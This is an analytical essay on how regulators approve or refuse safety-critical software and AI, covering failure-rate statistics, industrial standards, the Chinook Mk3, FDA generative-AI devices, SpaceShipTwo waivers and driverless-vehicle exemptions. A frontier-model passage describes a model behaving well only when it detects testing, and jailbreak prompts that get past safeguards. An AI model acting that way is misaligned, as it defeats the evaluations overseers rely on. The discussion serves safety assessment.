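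For a regulator deciding about the next release, the bigger problem is that many versions of the software drove the 271.3 million miles. Waymo pools the miles because each version has too few on its own. Pooling is a reasonable way to find out whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes, and the evidence that it has is strong, but the next version has not driven that far. Waymo relies on a safety case to argue that each new version is safe enough, and uses the crash record afterwards to check whether its process works.

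### Frontier models

These calculations all assume that the system stays the same, that future use resembles past use, that failures are independent, and that nobody is trying to cause a failure. The first assumption is only partly true of Waymo's record, and all four can be false for frontier models.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model handles ten million conversations a day for 90 days without causing a catastrophe, and that its developer then replaces it. Dividing 3 by the total of 900 million conversations gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of about three catastrophes per billion conversations. That rate would allow about 12 catastrophes a year. The developer would need 15,000 years without a catastrophe to show, with the same confidence, that the model meets the British limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people. The developer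 also has the full 90 days of evidence only when it withdraws the model.

Evidence that one model is safe may not carry over to its replacement. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and the only way they see to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time. Training a new model can be a much larger change than a bug fix, since it can change every weight, while a bug fix may change only a few lines of code.

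Some researchers are trying to reuse evidence gathered before a system or its operating conditions changed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that does this if the assessor has reason to think the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a driverless vehicle moving to conditions with fewer adverse situations. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, the assessor's confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to only 89.9%, and the gain then levels off. The developer of a frontier model would have to argue that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. The old record cannot be used to show this if the new model is more capable, because the record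 contains no examples of what the new abilities make possible.

Even when a model stays the same, people find new tasks for it and developers connect it to new tools. A million clean conversations about homework are little evidence about what the model will do with access to a company's servers.

Failures are not independent either, because every copy of a model has the same weights. A prompt that produces a dangerous answer from one copy will probably do so from the others. Test results can also depend on each other. If 1,000 test prompts are really 20 prompts with different wording, and the model responds to every version of a prompt in the same way, the developer has run only 20 tests. A clean result then shows that the failure rate is below about 14%, rather than below 0.3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference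 to tests that may be related in this way, so the assessor does not have to assume they are independent.

Some users of frontier models search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the measures a developer has added to prevent harmful use. If one prompt in a billion works, ordinary users may not stumble on it for months, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and can publish it for others. The failure rate then depends on how hard attackers try and how skilled they are, and a past period without incidents puts no limit on either.

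More testing doesn't help identify a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is like this, and otherwise expects it to be safe. The model would pass every test in either case, so after a million clean tests the probability is still 10%. By contrast, a model that failed one test in a hundred would almost certainly have failed within the first thousand. A record of real use is better evidence, but only if it includes the situations in which the model would misbehave. If the model would misbehave only when given control of something important, months of ordinary conversations would not change the 10% estimate.

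## When have regulators refused?

A regulator that cannot get evidence that an AI system is safe can keep it out of use. Refusals make news when they affect a well-known company, as with California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 or the 2026 US order against the frontier model Claude Fable 5. A refusal can also be a line in a technical standard, which gets much less attention.

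### "Not recommended"

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery safe, and several industries have based their own standards on it. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, based on how often it may fail dangerously. Part 3, which covers software, rates design techniques for each level. The 2010 edition has one entry on AI, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and the 2011 railway software standard, EN 50128, has the same entry with stricter ratings.

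| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (IEC 61508) | AI in IEC 61508-3 | AI in EN 50128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | No recommendation | Not recommended |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Not recommended | Not recommended |

Using the invented numbers from earlier, the campus shuttle's detector may miss at most one pedestrian in a million hours. That rate is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, so even a slow vehicle on a fixed route would be at the edge of what IEC 61508 advises against.

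Both standards define the rating as "positively not recommended", which is weaker than a ban. A manufacturer may still use the technique if it records its reasons, and under IEC 61508 the assessor should agree to them. But the assessor has no accepted method for judging a neural network, so the manufacturer could easily spend money on a justification that the assessor rejects. Understandably, people in these industries treat the advice as a prohibition. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), a paper on critical infrastructure, describes AI as "previously forbidden" there.

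"Fault correction" refers to software that works out how to recover when something else goes wrong, so whoever wrote the entry was probably not thinking of pedestrian detectors. Part 7 of the same standard, IEC 61508, describes AI as a very efficient support for supervising a system. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, concludes that the standard contains no usable information on AI. The refusal was therefore a default, rather than the result of anyone examining neural networks and finding them inadequate.

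IEC 61508's advice against AI also had uneven effects. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, by an engineer at the chip company Analog Devices, found no mention of AI in the car industry's safety standard. In theory, carmakers should then have fallen back on IEC 61508, but the paper observed that they were already using AI widely.

The railway industry has since given its reasons. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, renamed the entry "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", so it now plainly covers neural networks. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces part of a draft amendment from April 2026, which adds guidance but leaves the ratings alone. The drafters list four problems that they are not confident anyone can solve, even with techniques now in development:

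- getting training data that are complete and accurate enough
- verifying software whose structure nobody can analyse
- checking that it has learned the right function
- dealing with deliberate attacks and with correlations that have no causal basis

The draft does allow engineers to use AI to write code or tests, because the ratings apply directly only to the design of software that runs on the railway.

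### From advice against AI to conditions on it

In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC took a more permissive approach in a joint technical report, TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI by how well engineers can assure it and by how much safety depends on it.

Class I covers AI that existing safety standards can handle. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that make up for what is missing. Class III covers AI for which engineers can't identify such methods. According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall into Class II or III.

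The usage levels run from A1, where AI can make automated decisions inside a safety system, to D, where engineers have isolated the AI so that it cannot affect safety. At level D, a manufacturer can use any class of AI and apply the ordinary standards to the rest of the system. At every other level, according to the report, there is no known adequate method for Class III AI.

The shuttle's detector is at level A1, so the outcome depends on its class. To put it in Class II, the maker would have to show that extra testing and analysis reduce the risk enough, which is the same argument about evidence that it lost before. But unlike "not recommended", TR 5469 gives the maker and the assessor a specific question to argue about.

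A technical report contains only guidance. The committees intend to follow it with a technical specification, TS 22440, that sets requirements an assessor could apply. KAN wrote in 2022 that the revision of IEC 61508 then under way would not deal with AI either, so this separate document matters more than its status suggests.

TR 5469 came 14 years after the 2010 entry. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* describes AI applications in energy and cities that the old standard kept out, and argues that they would have helped sustainability. These uses are plausible, but nobody has measured the benefits lost or the accidents avoided during those years.

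### Eight helicopters in storage

The costs are much clearer for eight Chinook helicopters that Britain's Ministry of Defence bought from Boeing. In July 1995, the ministry decided to have them built to a new standard, the Mk3 (also called HC3), with longer range, night vision sensors and better navigation. Special forces needed the helicopters, which were to cost £259 million and enter service in November 1998.

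The National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), a report by the government's independent auditors, describes what went wrong. The displays for the new equipment would not fit in the existing cockpit. The Dutch air force's Chinooks had a fully digital cockpit that would have solved this, but the ministry could not afford it, so it chose a hybrid of the old analogue instruments and new digital displays.

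The flight instruments now relied on software, and someone had to show that it was sound. The contract did not require anyone to analyse the code against British defence standards, because officials expected to base the safety case on their avionics' similarity to those of the Dutch Chinooks. But no other Chinook had this hybrid cockpit, so the argument failed. By December 2001, Boeing had delivered all eight aircraft and met its contract, but the ministry could not use them.

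One of the avionics contractors later offered access to some of the software data. The National Audit Office (2004) warned that the analysis would be slow and expensive and might not succeed, because the older software did not suit the techniques for checking it. In the meantime, the helicopters could fly only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where the pilot could see well enough to manage without the displays. These limits took the doubtful software out of the safety argument, but they left the helicopters fit only for limited flight trials. The ministry wrote down the fleet's value by £205 million, to the value of its usable spare parts.

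The Fix to Field project was supposed to make the Mk3 usable for special operations. It moved slowly, and the Ministry of Defence, which needed more helicopters in Afghanistan quickly, dropped it in March 2007. Under the replacement project, Reversion, Boeing and others converted the aircraft to roughly the standard of the older Mk2 fleet. The conversion contract, signed in December 2007, was worth $115 million, according to ministry figures. FlightGlobal reported that the work included fitting analogue cockpit displays. The first converted helicopter arrived on 30 November 2009, eight years after the original delivery and 11 years after the first planned date.

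The whole programme cost about £422 million, or more than £50 million per helicopter, according to *Ministry of Defence*, the National Audit Office's 2008 report on the Mk3. The auditors thought Reversion would have been unnecessary if Fix to Field had moved faster. They called the abandoned project "well planned, technically mature, and affordable", FlightGlobal reported, although it would have cost £85 million more.

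The refusal changed the design but produced no better evidence about the original one, and nobody ever established whether the hybrid cockpit's software was dangerous.

### Was it worth it?

Grounding the Mk3 exposed soldiers to other risks. The UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), which presents the Public Accounts Committee's findings, describes how British troops in Afghanistan had fewer helicopters and made more dangerous journeys by road. For special operations, the ministry fitted Mk2 Chinooks with a night-flying package that made them harder to fly. The committee questioned whether the ministry should accept that risk at all. A news report, *Chinooks delay 'endangers lives'*, adds that the committee linked the package to two crashes. The ministry replied that the findings contained "nothing new".

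The harm avoided can only be estimated. The auditors' 2004 report used a planning model based on one helicopter lost per 75,000 flying hours, with each aircraft flying 500 hours a year. At those rates, eight Chinooks would have flown 32,000 hours in eight years, with an expected loss of 0.43 aircraft. The refusal would have prevented one additional crash on average only if the unproven software had more than tripled the accident rate.

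That is not absurd for faulty flight displays used at night or in cloud, and one crash of a loaded Chinook can kill dozens of people. Britain had reason to be careful because it had earlier put Chinooks into service with engine-control software that the ministry's own airworthiness assessors had not approved, according to Collins's *NAO report puts software at the heart of Chinook debate*. In 1994, a Chinook crashed on the Mull of Kintyre, killing 29 people. Some specialists suspected the software, but the cause remains disputed.

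Refusing to let crews rely on the displays in 2001 therefore looks defensible. The eight years of storage are harder to defend, and the refusal explains only part of them. The ministry could have asked for the evidence in 1995, when it was still negotiating the contract and had some power over the supplier. After the refusal, it took more than five years to settle on a remedy.

### Generative AI in medicine

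The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most medical devices that carry significant risk before companies can sell them. Whether any device the FDA has authorised counts as built on a generative language model depends on how much of the device the model has to run.

In June 2026, the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The app helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) lists UpDoc as a "drug dose" calculator cleared on 23 December 2025.

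The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc describes a "Conversation Service" through which patients can report blood glucose by voice or text, but it does not mention a language model. A healthcare provider sets the treatment plan, including the rules for adjusting the dose, and the software calculates each instruction from it. Any later update must keep the dosing logic "deterministic", so that the same inputs always give the same dose.

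*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, interprets this as AI conversation around a fixed core. Innolitics was not certain that the June announcement concerned the December clearance. In September, the trade publication MedTech Dive still wrote that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". The public record therefore suggests the FDA has cleared one device that probably contains a language model, and none in which the model makes the medical decision.

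The FDA cleared UpDoc on the kind of argument that failed for the Chinook. Under the 510(k) procedure, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an insulin-dosing system called d-Nav. The argument was stronger for UpDoc because it and d-Nav both calculate insulin doses from a provider's instructions. The FDA did not ask for a clinical study, and relied on software documentation and on tests of whether patients and providers could use the app safely.

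The conversation can still cause harm. If a patient reports a glucose reading of 104 and the model records 401, a correct calculation will recommend the wrong dose. Innolitics identifies errors in extracting facts and passing them on as the main risk from the language model.

Two other products have come close to authorisation without getting it. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes a model that drafts X-ray reports. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority review, but not permission to sell. Innolitics reports that another generative product, Limbic's Unpacked, is on the market under a pilot programme that lets the company collect much of its evidence after launch.

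The FDA's reasons for caution are fairly public. MedTech Dive reported that the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI at its first meeting in 2024 and digital mental health devices in 2025. The concerns before the committee in 2024 included invented answers and manufacturers' reliance on other companies' general-purpose models, whose training data the manufacturers may be unable to inspect. HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) lists further difficulties from a discussion paper that the FDA released in August 2026: users can ask a generative AI device almost anything, it can do many tasks, and similar questions can get different answers.

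The FDA's discussion paper suggests a new assurance method, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a device would first take benchmark tests and then have its competence confirmed in clinical use. The FDA would ask for more evidence from devices that act more independently or whose errors have more serious consequences. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* notes that the agency is also considering accepting less study before release if there is more monitoring afterward. None of this is policy yet, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

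The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, particularly in places with few doctors. The Chamber represents device makers and has an obvious interest, but the loss to patients could be real. Nobody can measure it yet because the devices that might have helped have not gone through the necessary trials.

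Keeping a specialised product off the market also protects patients less than it seems to, because they can still ask a general chatbot about insulin. The chatbot's developer needs no FDA clearance as long as it does not offer the chatbot as a medical device. Without the specialised product, some patients may turn to a tool that nobody has tested for the purpose.

Caution about generative AI has at least favoured safer designs, since a company can get to market more easily if it keeps the dosing rules outside the language model. UpDoc stood to gain from clearance and controlled its own software, so it could do the work needed to get it. In the Chinook case, Boeing had already met its contract, and the ministry that needed the evidence lacked access to the code. Under IEC 61508, a manufacturer that developed an assurance method for neural networks would have borne the full cost but shared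 the benefit with its competitors.

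## When have regulators waived the requirement, and what followed?

A regulator that lacks the evidence it asked for can also waive the requirement for one applicant and keep it for others. Officials who grant a waiver usually give one of three reasons: that the applicant has made the system equally safe in a way the rule does not provide for, that the public needs the system badly enough or soon enough to go without the evidence, or that the people exposed to the danger know about it and accept it.

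Only the claim of equivalent safety concerns how dangerous the system is. Public benefit and consent are reasons to go ahead despite the danger. US launch rules treat these grounds separately. *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015), an accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board, quotes the definition of a waiver as permission for an operator that "is not able to demonstrate an equivalent level of safety". The FAA, which also regulates commercial spaceflight, must still find that the waiver is in the public interest and will not jeopardise public safety. It therefore has to decide, without some of the evidence it would normally use, that the public is safe.

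### SpaceShipTwo

The FAA waived the requirement three times for SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was developing for the space-tourism company Virgin Galactic. A carrier aircraft released it at high altitude, and its pilots then fired a rocket motor. During re-entry, they could swing the tail upwards, using a mechanism called the feather, to slow the craft and keep it stable. Locks held the feather down at other times.

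To fly under an experimental permit, Scaled had to give the FAA a hazard analysis. The analysis had to identify hazards from failed components, software errors, human errors, the environment, poor design or faulty procedures. Scaled then had to reduce each risk and check that the remedy worked. The FAA's guidance even gave "using flight controls at the wrong time" as an example of human error.

Scaled's engineers correctly classed an uncommanded opening of the feather during the rocket burn as catastrophic. They then drew a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They considered human error only as a wrong response to some other failure, and assumed that the pilots would release the locks at the right moment because they had practised it in a simulator. Under that assumption, the feather could open only if the actuators on both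 sides failed. Scaled calculated that the probability of this was within its limit of one in a million, and the engineers concluded that they needed no further precautions.

That calculation did not include the risk of a pilot releasing the locks too early. If pilots did so once in 10,000 flights (an invented figure) and it always destroyed the craft, the risk would be 100 times Scaled's limit, however reliable the actuators were.

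Aviation guidance lets engineers assume that a crew will perform a task correctly only after someone has evaluated the task and found it reasonable. The NTSB found Scaled's evaluation inadequate. The simulator did not move, so pilots could not practise under the vibration and acceleration of a real burn. The feather also stayed shut in the simulator even if pilots unlocked it early.

### A waiver that nobody requested

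The FAA's space office issued the permit in May 2012 and renewed it in May 2013 without noticing that Scaled's analysis did not meet the requirements on software and human error. A second review found the problem after one of the office's safety engineers raised questions. The reviewers recommended that Scaled either request a waiver or supply more information. Their managers instead waived the requirements in July 2013. Scaled had not requested the waiver, took no part in the evaluation, and could comment only on which information was proprietary. The office issued further waivers in May and October 2014 for the same reasons.

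The FAA explained the first waiver in the Federal Register (2013), the US government's official journal. It wrote that Scaled trained its pilots thoroughly and ran its simulator at 1.4 times real speed to sharpen their reactions. It also noted that the company changed one thing at a time between test flights, used two pilots and two chase planes, and flew over a thinly populated area, and that the permit lasted only a year. The FAA added that the flights would stimulate economic growth and create business opportunities, including space tourism.

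Scaled was not using some of these safeguards. The NTSB found that every recorded full rehearsal for the final flight had simulated the rocket burn at normal speed. The only chase plane that day was a small aerobatic aircraft with a ceiling of 16,000 feet, about 30,000 feet below the point where SpaceShipTwo began its flight. Scaled's permit application had never mentioned chase planes. Scaled did carry out the training, but this was a safeguard against human error, which the FAA had just excused Scaled from analysing.

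On 31 October 2014, during SpaceShipTwo's fourth powered flight, the copilot was supposed to unlock the feather at Mach 1.4 (1.4 times the speed of sound) but unlocked it just after Mach 0.8. Near the speed of sound, the air pushed the feather open with more force than the actuators could resist, and the craft broke up within about three seconds. The copilot died, and the pilot survived with serious injuries because his parachute opened automatically. Scaled had programmed the cockpit displays to warn the crew if they unlocked the feather too late, but had given them no protection against unlocking it too early.

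The NTSB found that the probable cause was Scaled's failure to protect against a single human error. It did not list the waivers as part of the cause, but it criticised them sharply. It said the FAA had neither ensured that Scaled was using the safeguards cited in the waiver nor assessed whether they would protect against a catastrophic mistake, and recommended that the agency do both in future. It also wanted any waiver of the human-error requirement to rest on safeguards independent of that requirement. FAA technical staff told investigators that managers had filtered their questions to Scaled, and one evaluator described "political pressure" to issue permits.

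The copilot might have survived if the FAA had insisted on the missing analysis. Scaled would have had 15 months to do it, and could have adopted at least one simple remedy, requiring both pilots to agree before either touched the handle. After the crash, Virgin Galactic adopted that procedure and developed a device to block the handle during critical phases of flight. But the FAA had already accepted the inadequate analysis twice, and might have accepted a longer version with the same gap.

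The FAA was right on the narrower question of public safety. The wreckage fell over a desert and, as one would expect, hurt nobody on the ground. The remote location was a good safeguard because it didn't depend on the pilots or the software. The crash provides little evidence about the software part of the waiver, since the NTSB found that the vehicle's systems had worked as designed.

### Consent to what?

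The FAA's public-safety finding did not cover the two pilots. Congress had decided in 2004 that people should fly on commercial spacecraft by informed consent, and the FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006) put this into effect. Operators must tell crew and passengers about the risks, and state in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Congress also largely barred the FAA until 2012 from writing new rules to protect the people on board, and has extended the bar several times, most recently to 2028.

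Some requirements apply even with consent. The FAA's *Updates to Rulemaking and Waiver Procedures* (2018) states that the agency cannot waive the requirement for a launch licence or permit when somebody is on board. Anyone who petitions to waive a lesser requirement must explain why the waiver would not endanger the public.

There is a good case for letting adults take part in dangerous test flights, especially professionals who understand the work, provided they have been told about the risks they are accepting. The NTSB concluded that Scaled had not made sure its pilots adequately understood the danger of unlocking the feather early. The pilots' handbook contained no warning about it, and the last documented discussion of the relevant forces with the accident pilots was more than three years before the accident. The copilot had accepted the general risks of test flying, but a proper hazard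 analysis could have alerted him to this one.

### Vehicles without drivers' controls

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, without prior approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). But the vehicles must meet federal standards, and some of these assume a human driver. A car with no brake pedal, for example, cannot meet the braking standard. Under Part 555 of the federal transport regulations, NHTSA can grant a temporary exemption on one of four grounds, including that the vehicle is as safe overall as one that meets the standards. The agency must also find that the exemption is in the public interest, and it can attach whatever terms it considers appropriate, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026).

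In February 2020, NHTSA exempted Nuro's R2, a small, slow delivery vehicle that carries goods and no people, from requirements on mirrors, the windshield and one detail of the rear-view camera. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Notice of grant of a petition for a temporary exemption* justifies the decision on the grounds of equal overall safety and easier development of a low-emission vehicle. Nuro could deploy at most 5,000 vehicles over two years. It had to report on how the vehicles and their driving system performed, and inform the communities where they would operate.

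Nuro could easily argue for equal safety, since a vehicle with nobody inside doesn't need a windshield to see through. That argument did not settle whether the R2 could drive safely. Nuro's previous vehicle had used the same automated driving system and complied with every federal standard, because no standard covered the driving system. Nuro built far fewer than 5,000 R2s and later turned to licensing its technology to other companies.

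Zoox, which Amazon owns, carries passengers in a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. The company originally certified that the vehicle met federal standards. Zoox maintains that it did so in good faith, but acknowledges NHTSA's position that the vehicle needed an exemption. In a letter that August, NHTSA (2025) used a separate power to let Zoox give demonstration rides for a year, under 28 conditions. These included:

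- no fares, and no more than 50 vehicles at a time until Zoox had submitted a month of data and met the agency
- fixed operating areas, with no driving in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke
- a trained remote assistant on duty, ready to stop any vehicle
- notice of any crash or injury within one business day, plus monthly reports on lesser problems
- a warning to passengers, before they boarded, that the vehicle was exempt from some safety standards

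NHTSA could change or revoke the permission at its discretion. In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) then granted Zoox a Part 555 exemption from parts of eight standards until 31 July 2028. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year and charge fares, subject to state and local approvals such as California's permits. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates and keep its remote operators in the United States.

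NHTSA granted the exemption because it found overall safety to be equal, but that finding did not cover how well the software drives. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that the agency wrote that no performance requirements exist for an automated system that replaces a human driver. It therefore had no authority to demand better driving when deciding on an exemption. NHTSA could check that a Zoox stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal, but it could not make Zoox prove that the software notices pedestrians often enough, the claim that the campus shuttle's maker could not support.

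NHTSA never waived a safety case for the driving software, because no federal rule required one. It used the terms of Zoox's exemption to get some oversight. Zoox may operate only under "Operational Authorizations", which NHTSA can update and expand as the technology matures. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a note by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes such conditions as part of an emerging model for regulating automated driving.

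This oversight may not last. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes plans to update the standards that assume a driver, after which individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary". Companies that don't need an exemption wouldn't have to meet the conditions attached to one. Axios reports that Tesla had not sought approval for its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals either, and expected the rules to change. NHTSA is funding a three-year project to help develop the first performance standards for automated driving, so the old requirements could be removed before the new standards are ready.

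The SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced in the House in early 2026, would require developers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case. It would also raise the limit on exemptions from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000. The safety-case requirement would improve on current federal law, but preparing a safety case is much easier than getting an independent reviewer to accept it.

Zoox's record under exemption is short. In July 2026, NHTSA told the industry to fix a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency services. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its vehicles for a software update because, Carrier Management reports, they might not detect heavy smoke. The 2025 permission had banned driving in heavy smoke, but a vehicle cannot reliably meet that condition if it cannot detect the smoke. The recall dealt with the problem before the larger deployment began.

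Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there was "no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles are safe. That claim is too broad given Waymo's crash record, but it is fairer as a criticism of Zoox, whose fleet is far too small to have a comparable record.

### Europe's new-technology exemption and the Pentagon's urgent one

The European Union requires more evidence before granting an exemption. Under Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, a manufacturer whose new technology conflicts with existing vehicle rules must explain the conflict and submit test results showing that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. A national authority can then approve the vehicle provisionally for its own territory, and other member states may recognise that approval. The European Commission decides whether to authorise approval across the EU. If it refuses,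 the national authority must revoke the provisional approval six months later.

Tesla has used this route through RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, for its driver-assistance system FSD Supervised. The exemption covers behaviour that the ordinary driver-assistance rules do not permit, such as some hands-free manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. The human driver must keep watching the road, so Tesla's claim of equivalent safety covers the driver and the software together. That claim is easier to support than one about the software alone, provided that drivers do keep watching.

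The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. An urgent need may well justify using a weapon before the evidence is complete, since soldiers can die during the wait, as the Chinook case suggests. But urgency is no evidence that the weapon will work as intended, and civilians near the target have not consented to the risk. The waiver clause does not itself require a cap, an expiry date or a public explanation.

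### What makes a waiver sound

A careful waiver would have stated reasons, a cap on numbers, an expiry date, mandatory reporting and a named person who accepts the risk. The American cases compare as follows on the terms that are easiest to check:

| Exemption | Cap | Duration | Reporting terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceShipTwo, 2013 | No limit on flights | One year, then waived again twice | None in the notice |
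| Nuro, 2020 | 5,000 vehicles | Two years | Performance of the vehicles and driving system |
| Zoox demonstration, 2025 | 50 vehicles at a time, at first | One year | Crashes and injuries within one business day, plus monthly reports |
| Zoox commercial, 2026 | 2,500 vehicles a year | Two years | Crashes and inappropriate stops |

A cap limits the harm if the regulator turns out to be wrong. If Zoox deployed all 5,000 vehicles and each drove 50,000 miles a year (an invented figure), the fleet would cause about three deaths a year at the national rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used. If the fleet were ten times as dangerous, it would cause about 27. That would be terrible, but people would notice it quickly. A cap also limits what the regulator can learn about rare accidents.

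An expiry date helps only if renewal depends on new evidence. The FAA had argued that hidden errors would not build up to a dangerous level within a one-year permit, but it waived the requirement again the next year for the same reasons. Zoox, by contrast, could not use its demonstration permission to run a commercial service. It had to apply separately, and NHTSA invited public comment on that application.

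Stated reasons are useful because other people can check them. The FAA published its reasons for the SpaceShipTwo waiver in unusual detail, and anyone at the airfield could have seen that a chase plane was missing. But some of the FAA inspectors whom the NTSB interviewed didn't know the details of the waiver, and all of them believed that Scaled was complying with it. In the 2025 Zoox letter, by contrast, NHTSA imposed conditions that its staff could monitor but gave almost no reasoning about how safe the vehicles were. It also withheld the appendices and parts of several conditions as confidential business information.

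Reporting has to cover near misses as well as accidents, since a small fleet may have no serious accidents before the exemption expires. NHTSA required Zoox to report hard braking, lost connections and unplanned requests for remote help, which should happen often enough to show a trend. On SpaceShipTwo's second powered flight, the unlocked feather moved slightly without a command. Scaled therefore had a warning that air loads could overpower the actuators, though the movement happened at a different point in the flight than the copilot's mistake on a later flight.

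Requiring a named person to sign is supposed to make that person think hard first. George Nield, the head of the FAA's space office, signed the 2013 notice, but he was signing a finding that the public would be safe. Nobody signed for the risk that a pilot would unlock the feather too early, because nobody had written that risk down.

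## Can limits on use, or a simpler backup, stand in for proof?

A waiver lets a system into use with part of its safety argument missing. A regulator can also keep the requirement and reduce what the maker has to prove. If the maker limits where or how the system operates, its safety claim only has to cover those conditions. If the maker adds a simple backup, it can prove a claim about the backup instead of the main system. Engineers used both methods on conventional software long before anyone tried to certify a neural network.

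### How a limit shrinks the claim

An operational design domain removes cases from the safety argument. The campus shuttle runs only in daylight, so its maker doesn't have to show that the detector works at night. The maker does have to show that the shuttle stays in its depot after dark, but that is much easier because a clock can enforce the limit.

Much of the safety comes from the speed limit, because it determines how far ahead the vehicle must see. A vehicle that travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes with deceleration a stops within a distance of vt + v²/2a. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², that is about 4 metres at 20 km/h, 31 metres at 60 km/h and 138 metres at 130 km/h. Roughly doubling the speed from 60 to 130 km/h more than quadruples the distance, and a tyre lying on the road 138 metres away covers very few pixels in a camera image.

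Inside the domain, the maker still has to argue that its test pictures represent the people on the route, though the argument has to cover fewer kinds of picture.

### Lane keeping at 60 km/h, then 130

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway and let the driver stop watching the road until the system prompts them to take over. The original version allowed use only up to 60 km/h, which on a motorway usually means a traffic jam. It also limited use to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. These limits let a carmaker leave most of what makes the shuttle's claim so hard to prove out of its own safety claim. The vote on the regulation was 42 in favour and none against, with one abstention (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Regulation*), and it entered into force on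 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020).

In September 2020, Germany had already proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, 11 other delegations, including those of China, France and the UK, broadly supported the proposal, but Switzerland objected that the increase would be counterproductive and said it was reviewing its own traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h. The UN forum adopted the higher limit in June 2022.

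No cars had been approved when the higher speed was proposed, so experience with them cannot have prompted the proposal. There was hardly more experience by the time of the vote, because Mercedes-Benz, the first carmaker to win approval under the regulation, had started selling its system in Germany only the month before. The higher speed came with new provisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists rules on changing lanes, stopping safely, responding to emergency vehicles and collecting data. Each carmaker must still convince an approval authority that its own system can cope.

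The amendment therefore raised, from 60 to 130 km/h, the maximum speed at which a carmaker may try to prove its system safe. That is a reasonable way to write a general rule, but it is not an example of regulators widening a system's permitted use because of its record.

In 2025, the forum narrowed the domain again in one respect, with an amendment that restricts ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can "assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle" (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*). Parts of the German autobahn have no speed limit, and a car doing 250 km/h closes on one doing 130 km/h at 33 metres per second. If the slower car's rear sensors reach 150 metres (an invented figure), the faster car would reach it 4.5 seconds after being detected.

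### Fifteen hundred vehicles a year

The European Union also limits how many fully automated vehicles a maker may register. According to the European Commission, the limit is 1,500 of each type per year under the scheme that Regulation 2022/1426 supports. The rules tie each approval to a defined use, such as a fixed route or a car park, because the assessment "relies heavily" on the traffic scenarios for that use.

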